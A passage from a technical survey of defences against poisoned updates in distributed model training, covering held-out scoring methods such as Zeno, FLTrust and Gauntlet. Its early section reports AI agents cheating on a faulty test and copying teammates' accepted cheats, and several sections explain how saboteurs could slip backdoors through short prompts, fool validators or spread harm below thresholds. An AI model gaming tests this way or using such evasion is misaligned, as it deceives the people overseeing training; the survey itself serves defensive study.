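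Neither fresh held-out data nor the reproduction test would expose this problem. New records from the same database also contain the later details, and a fresh agent given the prompt "include length of stay", which is only a few tokens long, would get the same inflated score.

Bao and colleagues found that checking each variable's origin caught the problem in all ten tests, even after they had renamed the variables. A filter for suspicious names caught nothing after the renaming. However, the origin check rejects variables with no declared origin but accepts false declarations, so it protects against careless agents better than against dishonest ones.

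### How accepted cheating spreads

Karpathy expects the next step to be large groups of agents that share their experiments. In such a group, an agent can see what others submitted and whether it passed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the effect of seeing this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed and which they could pass only by a trick their instructions forbade.

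Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When no verdicts were shown, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

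Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not, but no agent in the large networks cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

These results suggest that the number of hostile updates may not stay fixed at 50, as the running example assumes. If the honest sources are AI agents that can read accepted updates, they could copy a cheat that succeeds. A saboteur could then spread a harmful method through sources with clean records. Vaid's agents could not pass the faulty test honestly, so copying may be less common where honest work can pass. A validator can reduce the risk by hiding each source's submissions from the others, although an open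 network may need to share them.

### What this means for a saboteur

The low rates of overfitting were found mostly among people and agents trying to build good models. They suggest that honest updates will do about as well on new data as on the held-out set. They are much weaker evidence about a source that wants a high score for a bad model, as Whitehill's attack on a Kaggle leaderboard shows.

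The experiment in which agents trained on validation data doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show what an agent trying to deceive the validator could do with only scores or verdicts. Bertran and colleagues changed the agents' instructions and gave them the data at the same time, and every successful exploit relied on the data. The boosting attack shows that verdicts alone can be enough to deceive a validator.

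The reproduction test would not catch a saboteur whose harmful method is short to describe. An instruction such as "add a yellow sticker to 1% of stop signs and label them as speed limits" would fit easily into 32 tokens. A fresh agent that followed it would reproduce both the good score and the backdoor. The test is meant to detect methods that depend on details of the validation set, and this method does not depend on them.

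A saboteur could encode some overfitting in the prompt. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16.6 bits, so 61 tokens could in principle hold all 1,000 verdicts from a boosting attack, leaving 67 of the prompt's 128 tokens to explain how to generate and combine the random guesses. The reproducer could then rebuild the overfitted model without seeing the validation set. The compressor would have to include this information in the prompt, but it works from the explorer's notes and code, which a hostile explorer could tailor to make that happen.

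Reproduction is more useful if the validator adopts the reproducer's model instead of the source's, and Bertran and colleagues' guarantee for short prompts covers only the reproduced model. A backdoor hidden in the submitted weights would not carry over to that model unless the prompt described it, and a 32-token prompt is short enough for a person to check. The validator would also have to supply the training data itself.

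A prompt that looks harmless can still bring in a backdoor. One prompt for a sentiment analysis task named a public pretrained model for the reproducer to start from. A saboteur could publish a backdoored model and name it in the prompt, which would add millions of unchecked parameters in a few tokens. To prevent this, the validator would have to restrict prompts to models and datasets it already trusts.

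## Poisoning defences that score each update on held-out data

Security researchers were screening training data with held-out examples in 2008, seven years before Dwork and colleagues published their work on reusing such examples safely. They focused on what to measure and how to act on the result, and less on what the decisions reveal. Most later defences come from federated learning, where the validator combines many updates in each round, so it may rank or weight updates instead of simply accepting or rejecting each one.

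### Training with and without the candidate

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) how an attacker could ruin SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' email. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate messages. An attacker can therefore send spam full of ordinary words, and once the filter has trained on it, it starts to mistake legitimate messages for spam.

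They tested two attacks of this kind. The dictionary attack used emails containing tens of thousands of common words to damage the filter as a whole. When these emails made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. The focused attack was meant to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, it changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

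Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter trains on it.

1. The validator draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from its existing email.
2. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. It counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. It repeats this with five different draws and rejects the candidate if the average harm is large.

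The effect of a single message is visible because the training set is tiny. One message in 21 is about 5% of the data, whereas in a normal inbox of 10,000 it would be 0.01%. Training on a dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the validation set, while training on an ordinary spam message made it misclassify at most 4.4 more. A threshold between the two caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate on ordinary spam could still be as high as 2.5%. Because all 120 were spam, the test didn't measure how often the method would reject a legitimate email.

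The method could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. Those messages changed the scores of words in an email that had not yet arrived, so they did little measurable harm on past email. The dictionary attack's harm was measurable on the validation set because it changed the scores of words that appear in nearly every message. A later variant measures a candidate's effect on the attacker's target alone, but the validator has to know the target.

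The method gives no formal guarantee, and it needs ten small training runs for each candidate message. These runs take little compute for a filter that counts words but are impractical for a large neural network. The method also tests each message alone, so it can miss messages that do harm only in combination.

### Removing the updates that do most harm

Fang, Cao and colleagues adapted the idea to federated learning in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). For each source, their validator combines all the updates into one model and all except that source's into another, then compares the two on a small validation set, without retraining. It then removes the c updates that do the most harm, where c is the assumed maximum number of hostile sources. One version measures harm by error rate, another by loss, and a third removes any update that either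 of the first two would remove.

Most of the experiments used 100 sources, 20 of them hostile, and 100 validation images of handwritten digits. The validator combined the remaining updates with one of three rules meant to resist outliers. Krum picks the single model closest to its neighbours, trimmed mean averages each parameter after dropping the extreme values, and the median takes each parameter's middle value. The table gives the final model's error rate on test data.

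| Combining rule and attack | No attack | Attack, no screening | Screened by error rate | Screened by loss | Screened by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, attack built for Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean, attack built for it | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median, attack built for trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| Median, attack built for Krum | 13% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

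Screening by loss worked better than screening by error rate, probably because 100 images are too few to show small changes in the error rate. Leaving out one source in 100 may not change any of the model's answers. Many sources therefore tie, and the validator removes some of them almost at random. The loss changes whenever the model's confidence does, even if every answer stays the same.

In several cases, screening made the model worse than no screening. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the screen removing honest updates. If 20 of 100 sources were hostile and the validator removed 20 honest ones by mistake, the hostile share would rise from 20% to 25%. They also warn that the screen slows learning from new kinds of data, because updates trained on such data can look hostile.

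No version of the screen protected Krum. One likely reason is that the test leaves out one source at a time. If several hostile sources send nearly identical models and the test removes the one Krum picked, Krum picks another, so the comparison shows no harm from either. Any leave-one-out test would have the same weakness against an adversary with many identities.

These figures probably overstate how well the screens work, since Fang and colleagues designed the attacks to defeat the combining rule and did not account for the screening. The method has no formal guarantee of its own, and it relies on an upper limit on the number of hostile sources, which an open network cannot provide.

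### Scoring the reduction in loss

Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) describe in a paper of the same name, scores each update directly:

score(u) = f(w) − f(w − s·u) − ρ‖u‖²

Here w is the current model's parameters, u the update, s the step size, and f the average loss on a small batch of scoring examples. The first two terms measure how much the update reduces the loss. The last term, with a small weight ρ, penalises large updates, because honest updates can more easily cancel a small harmful change. The validator ranks all m updates by score, discards the b lowest and averages the rest.

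However many sources are hostile and whatever they send, the highest-ranked update scores at least as well as the best honest one, the second-ranked at least as well as the second-best honest one, and so on. If b is at least the number of hostile sources, each update in the average therefore scores at least as well as a corresponding honest one. Xie and colleagues use this to argue that training makes progress even if only one source is honest.

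Their theorem limits the average squared gradient, which is near zero when training has settled. After many rounds the limit approaches

2(b − q + 1)(m − q)V / (m − b)²

where q is the number of hostile sources and V the variance of an honest source's gradient. With 20 honest sources and none discarded, the limit is 0.1V. With 12 hostile sources and 12 discarded, it is 0.25V, and with 19 of each it is 2V. If sources hold different kinds of data, a further error remains that grows with the share of updates the validator discards.

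The validator draws new scoring examples each round after the updates arrive, which restores the independence that Hoeffding's inequality needs for any one update. But the proof also wrongly treats the accepted updates as independent of the scoring examples, which the validator used to select them.

Suppose, for example, that the model is a single number, half the data points are at 1 and half at −1, and the loss is half the squared distance from the model to a point. The best model is 0, with an average loss of 0.5. One hostile source proposes moving the model to 1, another proposes −1, and an honest source with plenty of data proposes staying close to 0. The validator scores all three updates on one random point, with a negligible penalty for size, and keeps the best. Whichever point it draws, a hostile update scores best and the average loss rises to 1, although under the theorem it should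 barely increase. In this example, the possible harm shrinks in proportion to the number of scoring points, so the sample size matters more than Xie and colleagues suggest when they conclude that a single scoring example is enough in theory.

The Zeno experiments used four images a round to score updates. Twenty sources trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and 8 or 12 of them sent faulty updates. Some faulty sources trained on wrong labels, and others reversed the sign of their gradients. With 12 sources sending reversed gradients, Zeno was the only method tested that kept training from diverging. The tests with 8 faulty sources were less demanding, since a plain average also did well when honest updates cancelled the faulty ones. All these faults followed a fixed pattern, so the results are evidence about broken machines and static adversaries. The results do not show how well Zeno would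 work against sources that adjust their updates to its scores.

### Comparing each update with a trusted one

In *FLTrust* (2020), the validator collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains its own update on it each round. It scores the other updates by how closely their direction matches that of its own update, rather than by measuring the loss after each one.

1. The validator computes the cosine of the angle between each source's update and its own. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
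2. It uses the cosine as the source's trust score, replacing negative values with zero.
3. It rescales every update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The rescaling stops a hostile source from dominating the average with one enormous update. The validator leaves its own update out of the average, so the root data are used only to judge the other updates. According to *FLTrust*, about 100 examples are enough for this if they don't differ too much from the sources' training data.

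*FLTrust* proves a bound on the distance between the trained model and the best possible one, however many sources are hostile. The proof covers every model in the allowed range at once, so it still holds when the root data is reused against an adaptive adversary. Covering every model also makes the bound loose, as covering every possible verdict did for the union bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is 100, and reducing it to 1 would take a million examples. The theorem also assumes that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution as the root set, and that the loss function has a single minimum and curvature that stays above a fixed positive value, which is not true of neural networks.

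Scoring updates by direction leaves an attacker considerable freedom. An update whose cosine with the validator's update is 0.5 gets half of full trust, but its component perpendicular to the validator's update is 87% as long as the whole update. The attacker can use that component for changes that barely show up on the root data. *FLTrust* includes an attack designed against its own rule, in which the hostile sources adjust their updates each round to push the combined update as far as possible from the direction it would take without the attack.

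Later research has looked at attacks with other aims. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined an attack on accuracy with one on fairness, making the model less accurate overall and less equal in its treatment of groups such as men and women. In their experiments, neither existing robust methods nor hybrids of accuracy and fairness defences withstood the combined attack. Their defence, also called GuardFed, gives each update two scores, based on how far it departs from a trusted reference model and how large a gap it creates between groups. It preserved both accuracy and fairness in their tests. Those tests covered only the groups the validator chose to measure and attacks that combined altered group labels with random noise, so they do not show what an attacker aware of both scores could do.

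### Validators without a clean dataset

The server in a federated system often has no clean data of its own, because the system is designed to leave the data with the participants. Two earlier defences rely on the participants for validation. *BaFFLe* (Marson, Möllering and Karame, 2020) has several participants test an updated model on their own data and report whether it looks genuine. They check the error rate for each class separately.

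On two image datasets, BaFFLe detected all the backdoor attacks tested, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. In the running example, a rate just under 5% could mean rejecting up to 47 of the 950 harmless updates. If the validator tests the combined model instead of single updates, each false alarm also discards the updates from every source in that round. Checks of each class can expose a backdoor only if it also affects the model's predictions on ordinary inputs.

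*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) tests each source's model on participants' data before combining it with the others. Kabir and colleagues report that it stopped several kinds of poisoning and backdoor attack, including one designed by an attacker who knew the defence. The participants' data is more varied than a small central set would be, which should make it easier to recognise an honest source with unusual data.

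Hostile participants can also take part in validation, voting for one another's updates and against honest ones, and they may see a candidate model before the validator has decided what to do with it. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. It splits each update and each participant's validation data into unreadable shares held by several computing parties, which together calculate a score without any of them seeing the data. If up to c participants may be hostile, a committee of 2c + 1 participants judges each update using their own data, so honest members always have a majority.

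The committee size depends on how hard it is to obtain identities. If the adversary in the running example held 50 identities, each update would need a committee of 101 participants. If obtaining new identities took no effort, no committee would be large enough. The scheme also requires more than half of the computing parties to be honest. Under those conditions, Choi and colleagues report up to 50% better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 against an attack adapted to each defence.

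They also point out that a fixed public validation set becomes outdated as participants' data change. When the data in their experiments shifted from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, earlier methods lost up to 30% in accuracy or stopped improving. Participants can keep supplying recent examples, but these come from their training data, so the shared model may already have learned from them even though they are hidden from other participants.

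To make up for the shortage of data, some defences train a generator, a model that produces artificial examples, and score updates on its output. Wang and colleagues note that these defences often still need clean data or an unpoisoned model to guide the generator, so an attack in the first rounds can defeat them. In their design, FedFG, each participant trains a generator along with its classifier and uploads both. The server combines the generators and uses the result to test the classifiers.

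FedFG outperformed earlier methods on three image datasets. However, hostile participants can alter their generators as well as their classifiers, which gives them some influence over the data used to score their updates. The filter must therefore catch bad generators before they affect the scores it depends on.

### Gauntlet: screening strangers' work for pay

Lidin and colleagues used the Gauntlet scoring system for the 1.2-billion-parameter open run. It had to assess updates from more participants, called peers, than the validator could test in each round.

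Its main measure, LossScore, is Zeno's score without the penalty for size:

LossScore(u) = f(w) − f(w − s·u)

The validator first reduces each update to the signs of its entries, so all updates have about the same size and penalising size would add little. It scores them using a smaller step than training does, because large steps made the scores noisier and more often negative.

LossScores varied widely between rounds, even for a peer whose behaviour didn't change. The peers' order within a round was steadier, so the validator ranks the peers it has tested and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. Each peer's rating builds up over many rounds.

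To check that peers do their own work, the validator calculates LossScore twice, once on the peer's assigned data and once on random data. An honest peer's update should help more on the assigned data. The validator records which score is higher and keeps a running average of the results, which tends to be positive for honest peers and close to zero for those that ignore their assignment. The peer's final score is this average multiplied by its rating, so a copied update earns little even if it helps the model.

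A second set of checks takes little enough compute to run on many more peers. The update must arrive within a short window and have the right format. Each peer also sends two values from each block of its model's parameters, and the validator uses them to estimate how far the peer has drifted from the shared model. A peer fails if this estimate exceeds three steps. Each failure multiplies the peer's running average by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

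The validator scored only 5 peers a round but combined the updates of the 15 peers with the best final scores. At least ten of the 15 updates in each round therefore entered the model without a LossScore of their own, based on their senders' past behaviour. A peer could exploit this by building a good rating and then sending harmful updates. With 25 active peers, the validator would score each one about once in five rounds, and a peer that turned hostile would have a 33% chance of going unscored for five rounds in a row.

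Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may never detect some malicious behaviour, and that one bad update can get through before the peer's score falls. Their example is an update so large that it disrupts the model the first time the validator includes it. To prevent this, they rescale all updates to equal length before combining them, then keep only the sign of each entry in the combined update. This limits the size of any change. But where honest updates to a parameter nearly cancel out, a single hostile update can still decide the sign, and the parameter then moves a full step in that direction.

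The resulting model performed about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained centrally for the same number of steps. It scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, the same as the central model. It was half a point behind on a second benchmark and 0.3 points ahead on a third. The comparison is imprecise because peers could process as much data as they liked. The open run used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the central one.

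Lidin and colleagues also simulated the rating system with three peers. The rating rose for a peer that trained on twice the usual amount of data and fell for one that dropped three steps behind the others. These tests show that Gauntlet can recognise diligent and careless peers, but none of the three was trying to damage the model.

The validator scored updates on random batches from the training corpus, a large public collection of web text that every peer could read, so the scoring data were not held out in the usual sense. A peer gains little from learning which batches were used before, because the validator keeps drawing new ones. But the score can't distinguish learning that carries over to new text from memorisation of the corpus. If someone had planted harmful text in the corpus, updates that fit it would score better. Harm that leaves predictions of ordinary web text unchanged would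 not affect the score.

### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues reported on Covenant-72B, a model they trained with Gauntlet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different peers contributed. On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of these updates went into the model, with at most 20 allowed per round.

The run did not use the other 7.5 updates per round, about 31% of submissions, but this share can't be used to count attackers because some of those updates came from spare peers. Lidin and colleagues deliberately kept more peers active than the run could use, so that a replacement was ready when one dropped out. The rest of the unused updates failed the checks, scored badly or looked like copies.

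Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much data, scored 65.6%. K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion parameters, scored 65.5%. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, behind K2 at 82.9% and LLaMA-2-70B at 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the choice of training data and methods.

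The run is good evidence that strangers working for pay can train a large model without ruining it, since any attempt to degrade its general performance either failed or did limited damage. The run is weaker evidence about determined saboteurs, because nobody knows how many took part or what they tried, and the benchmarks would not reveal a backdoor.

The cost of taking part may also have protected the run. Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are among the most expensive AI processors. An attacker would have needed similar hardware to earn a good rating honestly under each new identity. A network that accepted updates from ordinary phones would not have this protection.

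### Comparing the defences

The published results don't show which of these defences is best, though the differences in their design are clearer. Raj and colleagues point out that studies in this field use different datasets, attacks, ways of dividing the data and measures of success, which makes their methods hard to compare.

| Defence | Data needed | Computation | What sources can learn | What it can miss |
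|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject On Negative Impact | trusted examples for training and validation | ten small training runs per candidate | which candidates the validator kept | harm to inputs unlike past ones |
| Rejection by error rate or loss | small clean set, reused | one extra combined model per source | which updates shaped the model | groups of similar hostile updates |
| Zeno | new examples every round | one test per source | little that helps in later rounds | updates that fit the scoring batch by luck |
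| FLTrust | small clean set, reused | one training run by the validator | roughly which directions it trusts | harm at right angles to the trusted update |
| Validation by participants | participants' own data | many tests per candidate | candidate models, unless encryption hides them | harm absent from honest participants' data |
| Gauntlet | random batches of training text | full tests of a few peers, quick checks of many | public scores and selections | bad updates from well-rated peers |

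Most of these methods reuse held-out data without limiting the answers they give. Fang and colleagues' experiments used the same 100 images to judge 100 sources in every round. The two methods with better protection are Zeno, which draws fresh examples, and FLTrust, whose guarantee covers reuse but is too loose to help with a large model. A validator could combine most of the others with a rule that limits how much leaks about the held-out data, but would need far more data than the experiments used.

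The ranking defences also need less accurate tests than a fixed threshold does. The validator in the running example needed thousands of examples to make almost no wrong decisions in 1,000 rounds. Zeno and Gauntlet can tolerate many wrong decisions, because each update makes up only a fraction of a round's average and later honest updates can repair small mistakes. Four images a round could therefore be enough against faulty machines. This approach works less well if a single accepted update can do lasting harm, or if an adversary spreads the damage over many rounds.

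### Why honest but unusual data looks like poison

Honest sources often have unusual data. A hospital may treat mostly elderly patients, and a phone's owner may write in a language that few others use.

Suppose 100 of the validator's 10,000 held-out examples are in a rare language. An honest update from speakers of that language corrects 40 mistakes on those examples but adds 80 elsewhere, for a net increase of 40. A hostile update that adds 40 mistakes and corrects none has the same net increase. Any threshold on the net increase will therefore accept both updates or reject both, because the total doesn't show the honest update's 40 corrections in the rare language.

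The problem affects scores based on loss and on direction for the same reason. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the validator's data, with the sign chosen so that following it reduces the loss. For a small step s, an update u reduces the loss by about

s · (g · u)

where g · u is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This is what Zeno and Gauntlet measure. FLTrust's cosine is the same quantity divided by the lengths of g and u. All three methods thus reduce an update with millions of entries to its agreement with one direction, which depends on the validator's own data. An honest source whose data point the other way gets a negative result, just as a saboteur does.

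Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, explain that hostile sources are also harder to recognise when participants have different data, because honest updates then vary so much that a poisoned one can easily resemble them. A filter strict enough to keep out the poison also removes honest sources. GShield uses no held-out data. It learns the normal range of updates during an early phase when all participants are assumed to be honest, and later rejects updates outside that range. It raised accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%, but an adversary that joined during the early phase could widen the range.

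Rejection can also make the problem permanent. If the validator keeps rejecting updates from speakers of the rare language, the model never learns it, so their next updates will need to change the model just as much and will look just as suspicious. A rating system like Gauntlet's would make this worse, since a source's low rating carries over from round to round. Gauntlet largely avoided the problem because its peers trained on portions of a common corpus, but hospitals and phone owners can't share their data that way.

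Relaxing the rules for sources that say their data are unusual would not help, because a saboteur can make the same claim. The validator needs labelled examples of the unusual group from someone other than the source it is judging. In the example above, separate scores on 100 such examples would show the honest update correcting 40 mistakes and the hostile one correcting none. The validator would still have to decide whether that gain was worth 80 new mistakes for everyone else.

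## Harm spread over many rounds

A validator that compares each update only with the model before it limits the harm from each update but not the total, so 50 hostile updates just within the one-point tolerance could together lower accuracy by almost 50 points. A stricter threshold reduces the total loss but doesn't eliminate it. If the validator rejects anything above 50 net new mistakes on its 10,000 examples, the adversary does best by sending updates that add about 40 mistakes each. Roughly three quarters of them pass, and together they lower accuracy by about 15 points. The adversary can do this without any knowledge of the held-out set.

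Drug regulators call the same problem bio-creep. They approve a new drug because a trial shows it is not much worse than the current one, the next trial compares another drug with that one, and after several trials patients may receive something clearly worse than the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies whether this could happen to diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating.

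One simulation tracked the share of sick patients a model detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures switching roles each time. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points on one measure if the other improved, so every version was an acceptable replacement for the one before. But every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Requiring each version to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions, not just the latest, limited the decline.

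### Comparing with a fixed model

A screen that rejects any candidate more than one point worse than the first model limits the total loss but does not protect the honest sources' progress. Suppose the error rate starts at 30% and each of the 950 honest updates lowers it by 0.02 points. Without the adversary, the run would end at 11%. Fifty hostile updates that each raise the error rate by 0.4 points would make it end at 31%, and every candidate would pass.

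Feng and colleagues saw this weakness in a second simulation, where the proposed versions improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy with a fixed reference performed like one that approved everything. A fixed reference also makes the measured change noisier as training goes on, because the current model answers more and more examples differently from the reference.

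The adversary can still stop all progress when each candidate is compared with the best model so far. In the example, it sends one update after every 19 honest ones, which together lower the error rate by 0.38 points. A hostile update that raises the error rate by 0.38 points is well within the one-point limit, and the next 19 honest updates only repair the damage. After 1,000 rounds, the error rate is still about 30%.

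A tighter limit protects more of the progress. If no candidate may be more than 0.1 points worse than the best model, the honest sources keep about 14 of their 19 points. But the validator would have to measure differences much smaller than 0.1 points, which takes several hundred thousand examples when the candidate and the best model disagree on 2% of them.

### Updates that prepare a later collapse

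All these rules rely on harm showing up in the score when it enters the model. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that delays the drop in accuracy. The attacker first sends data that leave accuracy almost unchanged but make the model fragile, so that one later batch of training data ruins it.

The attack relies on a small update u reducing the loss in proportion to g · u, its dot product with the direction g that reduces the loss fastest. The attacker chooses a trigger batch in advance and alters earlier training images so that g · u becomes strongly negative for the update this batch will produce. The alterations must also keep the current loss within a set margin. A validation score measures only the current loss, so it doesn't show that the attack has changed how the loss will respond to a future update.

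Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps, then ran the quiet phase for another 1,000. Accuracy was then 82.1%, and one step on the trigger batch reduced it to 27.7%. An ordinary poisoned batch without any preparation reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. The trigger batch in the main test was clean, so an honest source could have sent it.

The attacker had more power than the adversary in the running example. It could alter every image in the 1,000 preparatory batches, knew the model's parameters, and had to know the trigger batch beforehand. Pang and colleagues also considered a monitor that detects a fall in accuracy after it has happened. A validator that tests each update on a copy would detect the 54-point loss and reject the update. But it would wrongly attribute the loss to an honest source, and the current model would still be fragile.

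*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a later paper on detecting the attack, points out that the attacker spreads the effect over many states of the model, which avoids conspicuous changes to the clean examples. Inspecting batches one at a time is therefore unlikely to expose the attack.

### Why one round is not enough

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that rules for combining updates, such as taking the median of each parameter, cannot fully succeed if they ignore earlier rounds. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may behave in any way.) Attackers can push in the same direction every round while keeping their changes within the natural variation of honest updates, so that the changes can't be detected in any one round.

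A simplified case shows why more rounds do not help. Suppose 100 sources each send a number, and the model should move by the average of the honest sources' numbers.

- In the first case, all 100 sources are honest. Each sends 10 in 5% of rounds, because its data include rare but genuine examples, and 0 otherwise. The right average is 0.5.
- In the second case, 95 honest sources always send 0 and five hostile ones always send 10. The right average is 0.

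In both cases, the server receives about five 10s and 95 zeros per round. A rule that ignores who sent each number must give about the same answer in both, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them, however long training lasts. A server that records who sent each number can distinguish the cases, because in the second one the same five sources always send the 10s.

With enough sources, the theorem gives a lower bound of order δσ²/μ on the remaining error, where δ is the hostile share of the sources, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so training longer does not reduce it. The result covers rules that use only the sources' gradients. A validator with held-out data has more information, but if its scores are noisy, that noise can also mask small harmful changes.

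### Adding up evidence over rounds

Karimireddy and colleagues restore convergence with momentum, a running average of gradients that many training methods already use. Each honest source updates its average m with its new gradient g and sends the result:

m ← (1 − β)g + βm

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.99, this is about 100 rounds, and the standard deviation of honest messages falls to a tenth or less of its former value. A steady push in one direction doesn't shrink when averaged, so the attackers must make it much smaller to stay hidden. With a suitable rule for combining the messages, the remaining error then goes to zero as training continues.

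Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, detect hostile sources by adding up each source's gradients over a short and a long window. Their method, SafeguardSGD, removes any source whose total is too far from a typical one. Over t rounds, the random differences between honest totals grow in proportion to √t, while a consistent push grows in proportion to t. If attackers shift their gradients by 0.3 standard deviations in one direction each round, the total shift reaches four standard deviations of an honest total after about 180 rounds.

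The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with ten sources, four of them hostile. Training on the honest sources alone gave 91.7% accuracy. The table compares the method's final accuracy under three attacks with that of Zeno and the median.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Zeno | Median of each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift within honest noise | 91.8% | 33.4% | 21.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.4% | 22.0% |
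| Reversed gradients at 0.6 of normal size | 89.3% | 74.5% | 21.4% |

Zeno had withstood reversed gradients in its own paper. Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest that it failed here because a few examples are often not enough to tell which way a gradient points. They designed the last attack to stay just below their own method's limits, and it still lowered accuracy by about two points. To set those limits, they had to run the task in advance on an honest machine.

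A validator can add up each source's validation scores in the same way. At 2% disagreement, the total of t scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14√t mistakes. If the validator removes any source whose total exceeds four standard deviations, it will catch an adversary whose updates each add 40 mistakes after about three updates. To send all 50 updates, the adversary would have to keep each one to about eight added mistakes, which would reduce accuracy by four points in total instead of 15.

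This works only if the validator can recognise a source when it returns. An adversary with 50 identities can send one update from each, so each total contains only one score and the loss returns to 15 points. Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that the hostile sources stay the same throughout, and show that no method can converge if those sources change every round. They suggest registering participants in advance.

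Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, studied sources that occasionally switch between hostile and honest. In one experiment, 8 of 17 sources were hostile at a time, and a new group of 8 was chosen at random at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the group changed every 100 rounds, but momentum with β = 0.9 still worked well when it changed every 20. A long average still includes a source's hostile messages after it has become honest, and a newly hostile source still benefits from its earlier honest messages.

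Their alternative relies much less on the past. In randomly chosen rounds, each source computes many gradients for the current model instead of a few, and the server uses these larger batches to correct the bias in the smaller ones. A safety check drops the correction if it is implausibly large. On average, the number of gradients per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Dorfman and colleagues found that accuracy was stable at every rate of change in that experiment, although momentum did slightly better in another test with few hostile sources. The method reduces noise within a round, which a validator can also do by scoring each update on more examples.

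### Sources that earn trust and then attack

Some systems, such as Gauntlet, use ratings to decide how much a source's updates count, so a source can earn a high rating and then attack. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers that decide independently in every round whether to send a poisoned or an honest update. One round may have no hostile updates and the next may have many, so a rule that always removes the same number of updates discards honest ones in rounds with few attacks and misses hostile ones in rounds with many.

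How long a good rating protects an attacker depends on how fast old scores fade. Suppose the validator keeps a running average of the net new mistakes from each source's updates, using the momentum formula with scores in place of gradients. Harmless updates score zero on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The validator removes a source when its average exceeds four standard deviations of an honest source's average, so the chance of removing any honest source over 950 harmless updates is at most about 3%. The table shows how long removal takes, ignoring chance variation, if a source with an average of zero starts sending updates that each add a net 40 mistakes.

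| Weight of the newest score | Limit on the average | Hostile updates before removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33 mistakes | 3 |
| 1/10 | 13 mistakes | 4 |
| 1/100 | 4 mistakes | 11 |

Fast forgetting removes an obvious attacker sooner but leaves the average noisy. The limit therefore has to be high, which lets a patient attacker cause up to 33 mistakes per update indefinitely. Slow forgetting catches much smaller harm but takes longer. The validator cannot avoid this trade-off by lowering the limit. With a weight of 1/2 and a limit of 13 mistakes, it would remove the attacker after one hostile update, but an honest source's average would exceed the limit after about 5% of its updates.

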